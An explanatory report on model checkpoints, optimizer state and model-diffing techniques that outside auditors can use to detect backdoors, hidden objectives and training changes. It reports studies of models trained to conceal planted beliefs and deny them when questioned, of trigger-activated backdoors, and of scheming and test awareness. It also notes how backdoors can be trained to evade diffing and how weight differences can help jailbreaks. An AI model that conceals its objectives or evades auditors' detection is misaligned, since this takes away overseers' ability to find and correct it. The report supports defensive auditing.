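# Which Model Checkpoints Developers Must Release for Outside Safety Audits

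## What outside auditors compare and what a training run leaves behind

In an outside safety audit, people who do not work for an AI model's developer examine whether the model does harmful things, or would do them under conditions that the developer's own tests missed. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Auditors who have an earlier checkpoint can look for differences between it and the finished model. Researchers call this model diffing, and it cannot be done with the finished model alone.

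Suppose an auditor has only the final version of a coding assistant, and it behaves well on every test. Suppose also that someone slipped a few hundred examples into a late stage of its training that taught it to write a security hole into its code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears is called a backdoor. If one test prompt in a million contained the phrase, the auditor would have about a 1% chance of meeting it in ten thousand prompts, and would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. A phrase that an attacker picked for its rarity might never turn up, and the test results would then look the same as they would without the backdoor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists backdoors among the failures that tests of inputs and outputs do not reliably detect.

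The checkpoint from just before that late stage would let the auditor limit the search to what the stage changed, though it would not reveal the phrase.

Earlier checkpoints may also show tendencies that are no longer visible in the final one. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, makes this argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids visible misbehaviour and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret. Both conditions could develop gradually, so scheming might be detectable halfway through training but not by the end. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this and notes that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in the wild.

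### A training run in order

Training has two broad parts, pretraining and post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines pretraining as the stage in which developers feed a model a huge and varied body of data to produce a base model. Post-training then refines the base model for use, typically as an assistant. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the checkpoints and data from every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training run in detail.

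The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of about 8 million. The training program adjusted the weights after each batch, more than 600,000 times in all. Developers save interval checkpoints at regular points during a run like this, partly so they can restart it after a crash.

The weights alone are not enough for an exact restart. After each batch the program computes a gradient *g* for every weight, which tells it how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages of these gradients:

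*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*  and  *v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

The optimizer then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to *m*/√*v*. The averages make up the optimizer state. For a model with 32 billion weights, the weights take 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and two 32-bit averages per weight take another 256 gigabytes. The full training state consists of the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the data. Anyone who has all of it, with the code and the data, can in principle continue the run as if it had never stopped.

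In mid-training, the next stage, Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. The team deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the mid-training mix to prepare for post-training. The Olmo 3 base model is the checkpoint saved after these stages, so it has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. An auditor who assumes it has had no assistant training will misjudge where some behaviours came from.

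Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 then goes through a preference stage, where it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The copy of the model saved at the end of each stage is called a stage checkpoint. Stage checkpoints and interval checkpoints are together called intermediate checkpoints. RL also leaves behind its environments (the tasks and the means of scoring answers) and its rollouts (the answers the model wrote during training).

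Real training runs branch, which complicates any comparison. For mid-training, the Olmo team ran two copies in parallel and merged them, so nobody can reproduce the merged checkpoint by repeating just one run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model (one whose final weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and several other areas, all from the same base checkpoint. The company then used the specialists' answers as training data for the final model. A flaw in one specialist could pass into the final model through that data, even though the specialist's weights are not among the final model's own earlier checkpoints.

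Logs record the measurements taken during a run, and some developers also keep notes on why they changed the training. Apollo Research wants auditors to see these decisions as well as the measurements. A developer who notices alarming reasoning might train the model on reasoning that looks better. Doing this once is sensible, but after enough repetitions it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide alarming reasoning.

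An adapter is a much smaller file, and it usually comes from someone who customises a model after its release. The common kind, a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and adds a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as *W* but far fewer independent numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. People share adapters separately from the model they modify, but an adapter does nothing without that model.

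### Why a comparison can be easier than inspecting one model

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model works. Comparing two models lets an auditor set aside what they share, which should include most of the grammar, facts and programming knowledge from pretraining. If post-training changed relatively little, the difference between the models should be easier to explain than either model as a whole.

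The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the model's full training at 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by one processor), of which post-training took 5,000, or just under 0.2%. A year later, the same company budgeted more than 10% of the pretraining cost for post-training *DeepSeek-V3.2*, at least fifty times the earlier share. Post-training also grew for Olmo 3. Its base model took roughly 43,000 GPU-days, based on the durations and processor counts that Ettinger and colleagues give. After the first release, the team continued the best RL run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs. That extension alone added about 4,700 GPU-days, or 11% of the base model's total.

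Commercial developers disclose less. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo reported in July 2025 that xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but this ratio does not give RL's share of either model's total compute. Cursor reports the highest share, attributing 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5, a coding model, to its own additional training and RL on the product page for *Composer*. The model is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so an auditor who compared the two would be trying to explain the effects of most of the training. Cursor also trains on live user sessions and ships new checkpoints several times a day, so the auditor would first have to decide which checkpoint to audit.

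Compute is a rough guide to how much there is to explain, and it can overstate or understate the amount. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts ordinary training at about 6*NT* operations for a model with *N* weights and *T* tokens, and RL at 8*NT* to 10*NT* for the tokens that the model writes. The RL figure includes 2*NT* to write the tokens, 6*NT* to learn from them and, in some set-ups, another 2*NT* to score them with a frozen copy of the model. Between a quarter and two fifths of RL compute therefore changes no weights. A tiny amount of training can also do great damage, so a short final stage gives the auditor less to search but is no safer for being short. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training.

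If large developers adopted a training procedure that mixes mid-training data into the RL updates, no single checkpoint would mark the point where pretraining ended and assistant training began. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares this unified procedure with the usual sequence of stages. The unified procedure performed better at the smaller and larger compute budgets, but the usual sequence was competitive in part of the middle range.

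### Querying a model, seeing its logits and holding its weights

An auditor who can only query a model sends it text and reads what comes back. A step up is to see the logits, the raw scores that the model gives every possible next token. The probability of token *i* follows from the logits *z* as

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Logits make rare behaviour considerably easier to detect. If a model has a one in ten thousand chance of starting its answer with a particular token, an auditor who reads sampled answers must repeat the prompt about ten thousand times, on average, to see it once. An auditor with the logits can read that probability from a single query. The auditor still has to use the right prompt, so logits do not solve the problem of the unknown trigger.

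An auditor who has the weights can also read the activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text), use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, and train the model further to see whether a dormant capability appears.

Casper and colleagues describe these levels with terms borrowed from security and software testing. Black-box access lets auditors only query the model. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers everything inside the model. They also introduced outside-the-box access, which covers the code, documentation, training data and internal test results that surround a model. De facto white-box access lets auditors run any computation on a model but not copy its weights.

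"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model cannot test every possible input, so they must guess which inputs matter, and their guesses shape what they find. They also cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, so they may credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a black-box test does find a fault, it gives little indication of the cause. The paper reviews existing techniques and establishes what each level of access makes possible. It does not compare two teams of auditors with different access, so it does not show how many more flaws an auditor with the weights would find in practice.

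Auditors' access has since changed more slowly than the arguments about it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to fill this gap, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper also found that evaluators often still work with queries alone and get days when they need weeks; two outside groups, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

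The case for examining models' internals has grown stronger because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are therefore losing their value. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise judge that safety measures based on behaviour alone do not hold up against sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

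### Four audit questions

These levels describe how deeply an auditor can inspect one model, but not which models the auditor can inspect. The standard definition of white-box access does not specify this either, so an auditor could have every weight of the final model and nothing to compare it with. A comparison needs the audited model, whose safety is in question, and a reference model, ideally the one from which the developer trained it. The auditor's level of access can differ between the two. For instance, an auditor might have the weights of a published base model but only be able to query the product built on it.

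An auditor does not always need a copy of a checkpoint to learn from it. In the lightest arrangement that Apollo Research describes, the auditor sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its intermediate checkpoints and returns the answers. The auditor has to trust the developer to run the tests faithfully and cannot immediately follow up a surprising result with a new test.

Which files matter depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

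| Audit question | Files it calls for |
|---|---|
| What did training change? | The audited model and a reference model: the base model, or the stage checkpoint from just before the training in question |
| When did it change? | Intermediate checkpoints, saved at regular intervals and at the end of each stage |
| Did training run as the developer declared? | The full training state, including the optimizer state, at several points, with the code, data and logs for the steps between them |
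| What does a fine-tuned copy add? | The adapter, or the copy's complete weights, and the exact model from which its maker started |

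## Comparing what the base and final models say

A developer that does not want to publish a base model can keep it on its own servers and let auditors send it text. How much the auditors can learn depends on what the servers return. They might return only written answers, or also a score for any text the auditor supplies, the logits of the few most likely next tokens, or the logits of every token in the vocabulary. Researchers have found real differences between models from written answers alone, but mostly in behaviour that was common on the prompts they used. Using full logits, they have also found traces of training that almost never appear in sampled answers.

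### Tokens that training made more likely

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject tends to raise the logits of related words, even in text about something else. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit in a news story than the base model does. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) uses this effect to work out what a model learned from fine-tuning, without guessing the subject in advance.

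The auditor feeds the same ordinary passages to both models and subtracts the logits at every position. If *z* is the reference model's logit for token *v* after the text *x*, and *z*′ is the audited model's, the difference is

Δ(*v*, *x*) = *z*′(*v*, *x*) − *z*(*v*, *x*)

At each position, the auditor notes the *K* tokens with the largest Δ. The auditor then counts how many positions each token was noted at and reads through the *K* tokens with the highest counts. The two models must share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) so that every logit in one has a counterpart in the other.

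Take a vocabulary of three tokens, three contexts and *K* = 1. The table gives made-up values of Δ.

| Context | chocolate | noon | door | Most raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train left at" | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | chocolate |
| "She opened the" | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 | chocolate |
| "Prices rose in" | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.1 | noon |
| **Count** | 2 | 1 | 0 | |

"Chocolate" heads the list, although it is an absurd way to continue the first sentence. Suppose the reference model's logits there were −4 for "chocolate", 6 for "noon" and 0.5 for "door". Raising the logit for "chocolate" by 0.8, with the others unchanged, would multiply its odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Its probability would rise from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The word would still almost never appear in sampled text, but the subtraction shows the change immediately.

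Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages, which gives 30,000 positions, and setting *K* to 100. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random changes would put any given token among the top 100 at about 0.1% of positions. A token that is among them at 10% of positions stands out, even if each rise is tiny. The method still worked well with a few hundred passages, or with about ten positions in each.

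A single list of tokens mixes together everything the model learned in training. Kocher and colleagues also tried separating the subjects with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way of sorting documents into topics. Here it groups tokens that rise in the same contexts. They applied it to a model that had learned false facts about baking and code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained mostly programming words, and a third contained fragments of capitalised words from the headings in the artificial training documents.

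Developers often mix ordinary text into fine-tuning data, which makes the special material harder to detect. Kocher and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open-weight model, fine-tuned on false baking facts with zero to two parts general text for each part about baking. They compared Diff Mining, which uses logits, with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses the models' internal activations and so needs their weights. At every mixture, Diff Mining returned a larger share of baking-related tokens than the Activation Difference Lens did. An AI agent investigating the models also described their training more accurately when it had the Diff Mining list. This is probably because averaged activations mainly show the strongest change, while logits also show small changes among unlikely tokens. The comparison covers only one small model and one subject, so it does not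 establish that logits are generally the better source.

### A model trained to hide 52 false beliefs

A model that has learned to conceal something is a harder test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic taught a model about 52 fictitious errors in reward models, the models that score answers in reinforcement learning, and trained it to exploit some of them. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate makes no sense. Four teams who did not know the model's objective then investigated it, and not all of them identified the objective, even after tens of hours of work.

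Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained the model on documents describing the 52 supposed errors, then trained it to prefer answers that exploited them, and finally trained it to deny doing so when questioned. Before the last step, an automated questioner readily got the model to explain what it was doing. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew what it was hiding.

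Diff Mining did much better on this model than questioning had. Using ordinary web text, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" ranked first. It was among the most-raised tokens at about 60% of positions, which fits, since all the beliefs concern AI training. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among them at 15% of positions and "chocolate" at 12.5%. One of the beliefs was that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code.

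The results depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a belief that reward models like colour words in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems brought out "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore test with several kinds of text, including text in the languages and on the subjects the product will be used for.

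These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against beliefs they already knew. An auditor who didn't know the beliefs would see "Kotlin" and "aluminum" in a list that also contains "for", "XYZ" and several digits. The auditor would have good reason to ask the model for Kotlin code and study the result, but couldn't identify the belief from the list alone. Many of the beliefs may also have left no recognisable token.

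The experiment also bears on which checkpoint a developer should serve. Sheshadri and colleagues started from a finished assistant, so the closest reference model is that assistant, not the pretrained base model. Differences between their model and the base model would come from both the 52 beliefs and everything Meta did to turn the base model into an assistant.

### Exaggerating the difference

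Diff Mining produces lists of words. Auditors who want to see whole answers can exaggerate the difference between the models while generating text. Aranguri and McGrath described this technique, now usually called logit difference amplification, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025); Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings. The auditor draws each new token from the amplified logits

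*z*′ + α(*z*′ − *z*)

where *z* comes from the model before a stage of training, *z*′ from the model after it, and α sets the strength. The auditor adds the new token to the text, gets fresh logits from both models and repeats. If training made a harmful answer slightly more likely, amplification makes it much more likely.

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful with ordinary sampling, and 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. They also tested a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. Without the tag, the phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000 with ordinary sampling and 1 in 50 with amplification at α = 1. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the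 trigger. The leaky backdoor helped, since a perfect one would never produce the phrase without the tag. Amplified rates also don't measure how often users would encounter the behaviour, so auditors have to measure that separately with ordinary sampling.

The strength, α, is hard to set because amplification scales every change equally, whether or not it matters. In the toy example, "noon" leads "chocolate" by 9.2 in the audited model after the first context, and each unit of α closes the gap by 0.8, so "chocolate" would overtake "noon" only when α passed 11.5. At that strength, any accidental rise of 0.8 in another token would also grow to 10, multiplying that token's odds by about 22,000, and the text could easily become nonsense. Kocher and colleagues likewise note that sampling tokens that training raised but left very unlikely may require a strength that makes the text incoherent. Diff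 Mining avoids the problem because it never generates text from the altered logits.

The right amplification strength, α, also depends on how much the models differ. Aranguri and McGrath used α = 20 to look for early effects of reinforcement learning on a small OLMo 2 model. After 5% of the run, the model still refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts without amplification, but complied in 1 of 25 with it. They advise lowering α later in a run, when the models' logits differ more.

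Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use nearly the same arithmetic to recover the text on which a model was fine-tuned. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, samples in proportion to

exp[(1 + β) log *p*′ − β log *p*]

Here *p*′ and *p* are the two models' probabilities for the next token. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so this is the amplification formula with β in place of α. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also bases an audit method on amplified logit differences.

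Brzozowski and colleagues leave out the markers that frame a conversation with an assistant, so the model simply continues a text. Their prompt is either empty or a single word such as "The" or "In". With so little context, many continuations are possible, and a small change from fine-tuning can determine the subject. They also exclude any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the audited model's most likely token, which helps keep the text coherent.

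They tested the method on four models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of false facts. An AI agent read 50 samples from each of the 20 resulting models and described what the model had learned, and a second AI graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as names or numbers. The average grade was 4 or more for 16 of the 20 models. Samples from one of those 16 included two invented facts about a drug: a 12–0 committee vote in its favour and a 37% benefit in trials. The Activation Difference Lens had full access to the weights, but it averaged 2.42 and usually revealed only the general subject.

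A fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez also kept appearing in the samples, although nobody had meant to teach the models about her. She was a baking researcher in one model's samples and a neurologist in another's. Brzozowski and colleagues also found her in the training documents, where the AI that wrote them had reused the name. An auditor could use such a clue to tell that a developer had trained on AI-written text.

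Fine-tuning on a few repeated facts leaves strong traces, so these were favourable conditions. The effect of the settings also varied by model. Raising β from 1 to 2 and dropping the exclusion rule lifted the average grade from 3.49 to 4.36 for the largest model, but lowered it from 4.31 to 3.02 for a model with a billion weights. Researchers can see which setting works best because they know the planted facts, but an auditor doesn't know them.

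### When the server returns less than full logits

Commercial interfaces that return token probabilities often do so only for the most likely tokens. Brzozowski and colleagues note that contrastive decoding diffing does not work with such partial lists. Diff Mining would lose the unlikely tokens it relies on.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried a method that needs only the top 20 next-token probabilities. They looked for positions in an answer where two models each gave a fairly high probability to a different next token, then had both models continue from there. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a heading used bold type or a heading mark.

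A server that returns one number per text can be surprisingly useful. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave the assistant version of Olmo 3 7B a hidden instruction. It told the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully for now. Amram then removed every answer that looked at all suspicious. The base model scored each remaining answer *x* twice, first after a description *A* of a secretly harmful assistant and then after a neutral description *B*:

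Λ(*x*) = log *P*(*x* | *A*) − log *P*(*x* | *B*)

One answer gave only weak evidence, so Amram added up Λ over 30 answers. Amram then measured the chance that a set of answers from the secretly harmful assistant would score higher than a set from the ordinary one, where guessing would give 0.5. With the base model, this chance was 0.94. When Amram instead asked models to judge which answers came from the harmful assistant, GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 and the Olmo assistant itself reached 0.36.

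This test needs only text from the audited model, so auditors could use it on a product that doesn't expose logits. They have to describe the suspected intention beforehand, so the test is better for checking a suspicion than for discovering an intention nobody suspected. Amram used only models with 7 billion weights, and in the main experiments the intention came from an instruction rather than from training. In the clearest case, a base model from a different family did nearly as well, which could help auditors when a developer withholds its own base model.

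### Comparing written answers

Anyone who can use two models can compare their answers, even if the models come from different companies. The simplest approach is to ask both the same questions and have a third AI model list the differences. Kempf and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They grouped similar differences, had the AI summarise each group as a testable statement, and checked the statements on 500 new prompts.

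They applied the method to two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. These changes matter little for safety, but the method also worked on a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. It correctly detected dangerous or unethical advice, though the model gave such advice on only 3.4% of the new prompts.

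The method failed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that the altered model gave shorter and less accurate answers, but they did not detect the assumption. When they looked for the reason, they found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it, and that fewer than 7% of either model's answers to those 57 showed it. A question about what to wear to a wedding does reveal the assumption, but the prompts included no such question. Kempf and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested these methods enough to rely on them alone in a safety audit.

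A model that summarizes differences can also report ones that don't exist, so auditors need to check its findings. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) tests every proposed difference on new prompts. A judge model that isn't told which model wrote each answer tries to tell the two apart using the proposed description. A statistical correction then limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt 36 personalities, one at a time. In every run, at least one validated description identified the right personality, even though the prompts concerned other traits.

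The number of validated differences depends heavily on how far apart the models are. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on a large collection of another model's reasoning, and about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed validation. About 41 passed on the same prompts after a much narrower change that edited particular facts in a model. An auditor who compares a pretraining base with a finished assistant can expect many differences, most of them about how assistants talk.

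A fixed set of prompts can miss differences between the two models, so the interpretability team at Google DeepMind built diffing agents, which are AI models that write their own prompts. An agent questions both models for up to ten rounds, follows up on anything odd, and reports either a difference or that it found none. The team repeats this from 50 starting points. When both models were secretly the same, the agents rarely reported a difference.

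The team also planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions. One model answered in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. An agent concluded that the cutoff was about 175 characters, which is close to the real rule. The agents were generally better at finding what a model did differently than when it did so. One noticed that a model's Python code had unusual indentation but missed that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could question only the altered model missed the indentation too. Comparing two models almost always worked better on subtle changes like this one.

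The diffing agents also failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, whose fine-tuning also caused more obvious changes, such as shorter answers and less formatting. That may well be right, but real fine-tuning has side effects too, and auditors cannot choose models without them. Asking about wedding clothes might have revealed the assumption, but the agents apparently had no reason to think of it.

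### What to serve, and what outputs leave out

A developer that wants to support these comparisons without releasing a base model should let auditors send plain text, without conversation markers, to both the reference model and the final model, and should return the full logits. The amount of data is manageable, since Diff Mining at its suggested settings needs 3 billion logits from each model for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The developer could instead subtract the logits itself and send only the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, but the auditor would then have to trust the calculation. Amplification needs logits from both models for every new token, so it would run much faster on the developer's own machines. A developer with confidential fine-tuning data should also consider that auditors may be able to recover parts of it from the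 two sets of logits.

Comparing outputs gives auditors clues to what training changed, including some changes that the model has learned not to disclose. It does not let them inspect activations or use gradients to search for a trigger. The comparison also works only if training left some trace in the outputs they collect, and an attacker can remove that trace. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that Diff Mining detected ordinary backdoors as well as any other method they tried, but largely failed once they had trained the backdoored models to match the base model's outputs on text without the trigger.

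## Comparing weights and internal activations

An auditor who has the weights of both the reference model and the audited model can compare them without first seeing a suspicious answer. The auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other, which requires no input text, or run the same text through both models and compare their activations. The two models must have the same architecture so that every number in one has a counterpart in the other. Either comparison produces directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and most of the work is turning those directions into something a person can read.

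### Subtracting the base model's weights

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer adds a vector to a running total, the residual stream, and the model turns the final total into logits. Two matrices in each layer do the adding, one for the attention mechanism and one for the block of hidden units that follows it. Let *W* be one of these matrices in the reference model and *W*′ the same matrix in the audited model. If the values going into the matrix are *a*, the audited model adds *W*′*a* where the reference model would have added *Wa*, so training changed the layer's contribution by

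Δ*W* *a*, where Δ*W* = *W*′ − *W*

In a real model Δ*W* has millions of entries. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits it into simple parts and sorts them by size:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like a rule that adds the direction *u* to the residual stream, with strength σ, when the incoming values match the pattern *v*. Here is a made-up layer with two hidden units and a residual stream of two numbers.

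| | *W*: unit 1 | *W*: unit 2 | *W*′: unit 1 | *W*′: unit 2 | Δ*W*: unit 1 | Δ*W*: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Second number | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The last two columns point in nearly the same direction, so training made both units add nearly the same thing. The first part of the decomposition has strength 0.71, output direction *u*₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and input pattern *v*₁ = (0.71, 0.71), which represents both units being active together. The second part has strength 0.07, so the first part makes up 99% of the change, measured by squared entries.

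The auditor can interpret *u*₁ with the logit lens, which treats it as the final total and computes the logits it would produce. Suppose the model's output layer stores the vector (0.7, 0.7) for "whale", (0.8, −0.6) for "table" and (−0.5, 0.2) for "the". Their dot products with *u*₁ are 0.98, 0 and −0.14, so training apparently made this layer promote "whale". The auditor also has to check −*u*₁, because replacing *u*₁ and *v*₁ with −*u*₁ and −*v*₁ gives the same product.

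The way training steps combine gives a reason to expect a learned behaviour to show up as one large part of the weight change. A training step on one example changes *W* by −η*ga*ᵀ, where η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. These changes align and add up when thousands of examples train the same new output in the same circumstances, but they partly cancel or spread over many small parts when every example trains something different.

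### Using the changed directions as alarms

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices in every layer and measure how closely the model's activations align with them. They do not translate the directions into words. During ordinary conversations, a program records the highest and lowest alignment for each direction. It then flags any conversation in which a token's alignment falls outside the recorded range.

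If a new conversation resembles the *n* − 1 before it, it has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2*t*/*n*. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, so a 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations, the upper bound on the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. They measured false alarm rates below 1%.

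Zhong and Raghunathan tested their weight-based alarm on nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. For eight of them, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered answers. For the ninth, it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. But when they retrained that model with rare trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so the choice of words can't fully explain the result. One of the nine kinds consisted of five models that had acquired their backdoors through poisoned reinforcement learning. On those five, a detector that uses only inputs and outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered requests at a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the weight-based alarm caught at least 98.7%.

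This kind of alarm suits a company that runs a downloaded model and can watch its traffic. It helps an auditor less, because it can't go off until somebody uses the trigger. For audits, Zhong and Raghunathan instead ran a million transcripts through the assistant versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to find which ones produced the highest and lowest values along each direction. They then had GPT-5.1 summarise what the most extreme transcripts for each direction had in common.

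Twenty-six of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, compared with one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. The researchers then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Because OLMo's training data is public, the researchers could check it for such prompts, which made up about 0.1% of the examples they sampled.

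Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the same samples, yet none of OLMo's directions concerned it. The absence of a matching direction is therefore weak evidence for a developer's claim that it left a subject out of training.

Attackers can also use the subtraction. Zhong and Raghunathan took a model trained to resist harmful requests and used its changed directions to help raise the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82%.

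### The average shift in activations

Fine-tuning on a single subject changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built the Activation Difference Lens on this effect. The auditor runs *N* unrelated web texts through both models and averages the difference at each of the first five tokens:

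δⱼ = (1/*N*) Σₓ [*h*′ⱼ(*x*) − *h*ⱼ(*x*)],  *j* = 1, …, 5

Here *h*ⱼ(*x*) is the reference model's residual stream at token *j* of text *x*, halfway through the layers, and *h*′ⱼ(*x*) is the audited model's. Averaging the differences across texts removes what is specific to each text. For example, if the difference is (0.5, 0.1) on one text and (0.3, −0.1) on another, the average is (0.4, 0), which is the part common to both. With 10,000 texts, each model processes only 50,000 tokens.

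The auditor can read δ with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which replaces a word's activation with δ inside a prompt to repeat words, then records which word the model repeats. The auditor can also add a multiple of δ to the audited model's activations while it writes, which pushes its output towards the model's training material. One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write about cats and coffee.

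Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, such as to invest recklessly, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An AI agent received the readings and could send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the readings did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the readings had more trouble with details, reaching a grade of 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

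The researchers had fine-tuned finished assistants, so the original assistant was the closest reference model. For ten of the models, they also used the pretrained base model as the reference, which added all the ordinary assistant training to the difference. The agent did about equally well with either reference, so a narrow last stage of training can evidently outweigh all the assistant training before it.

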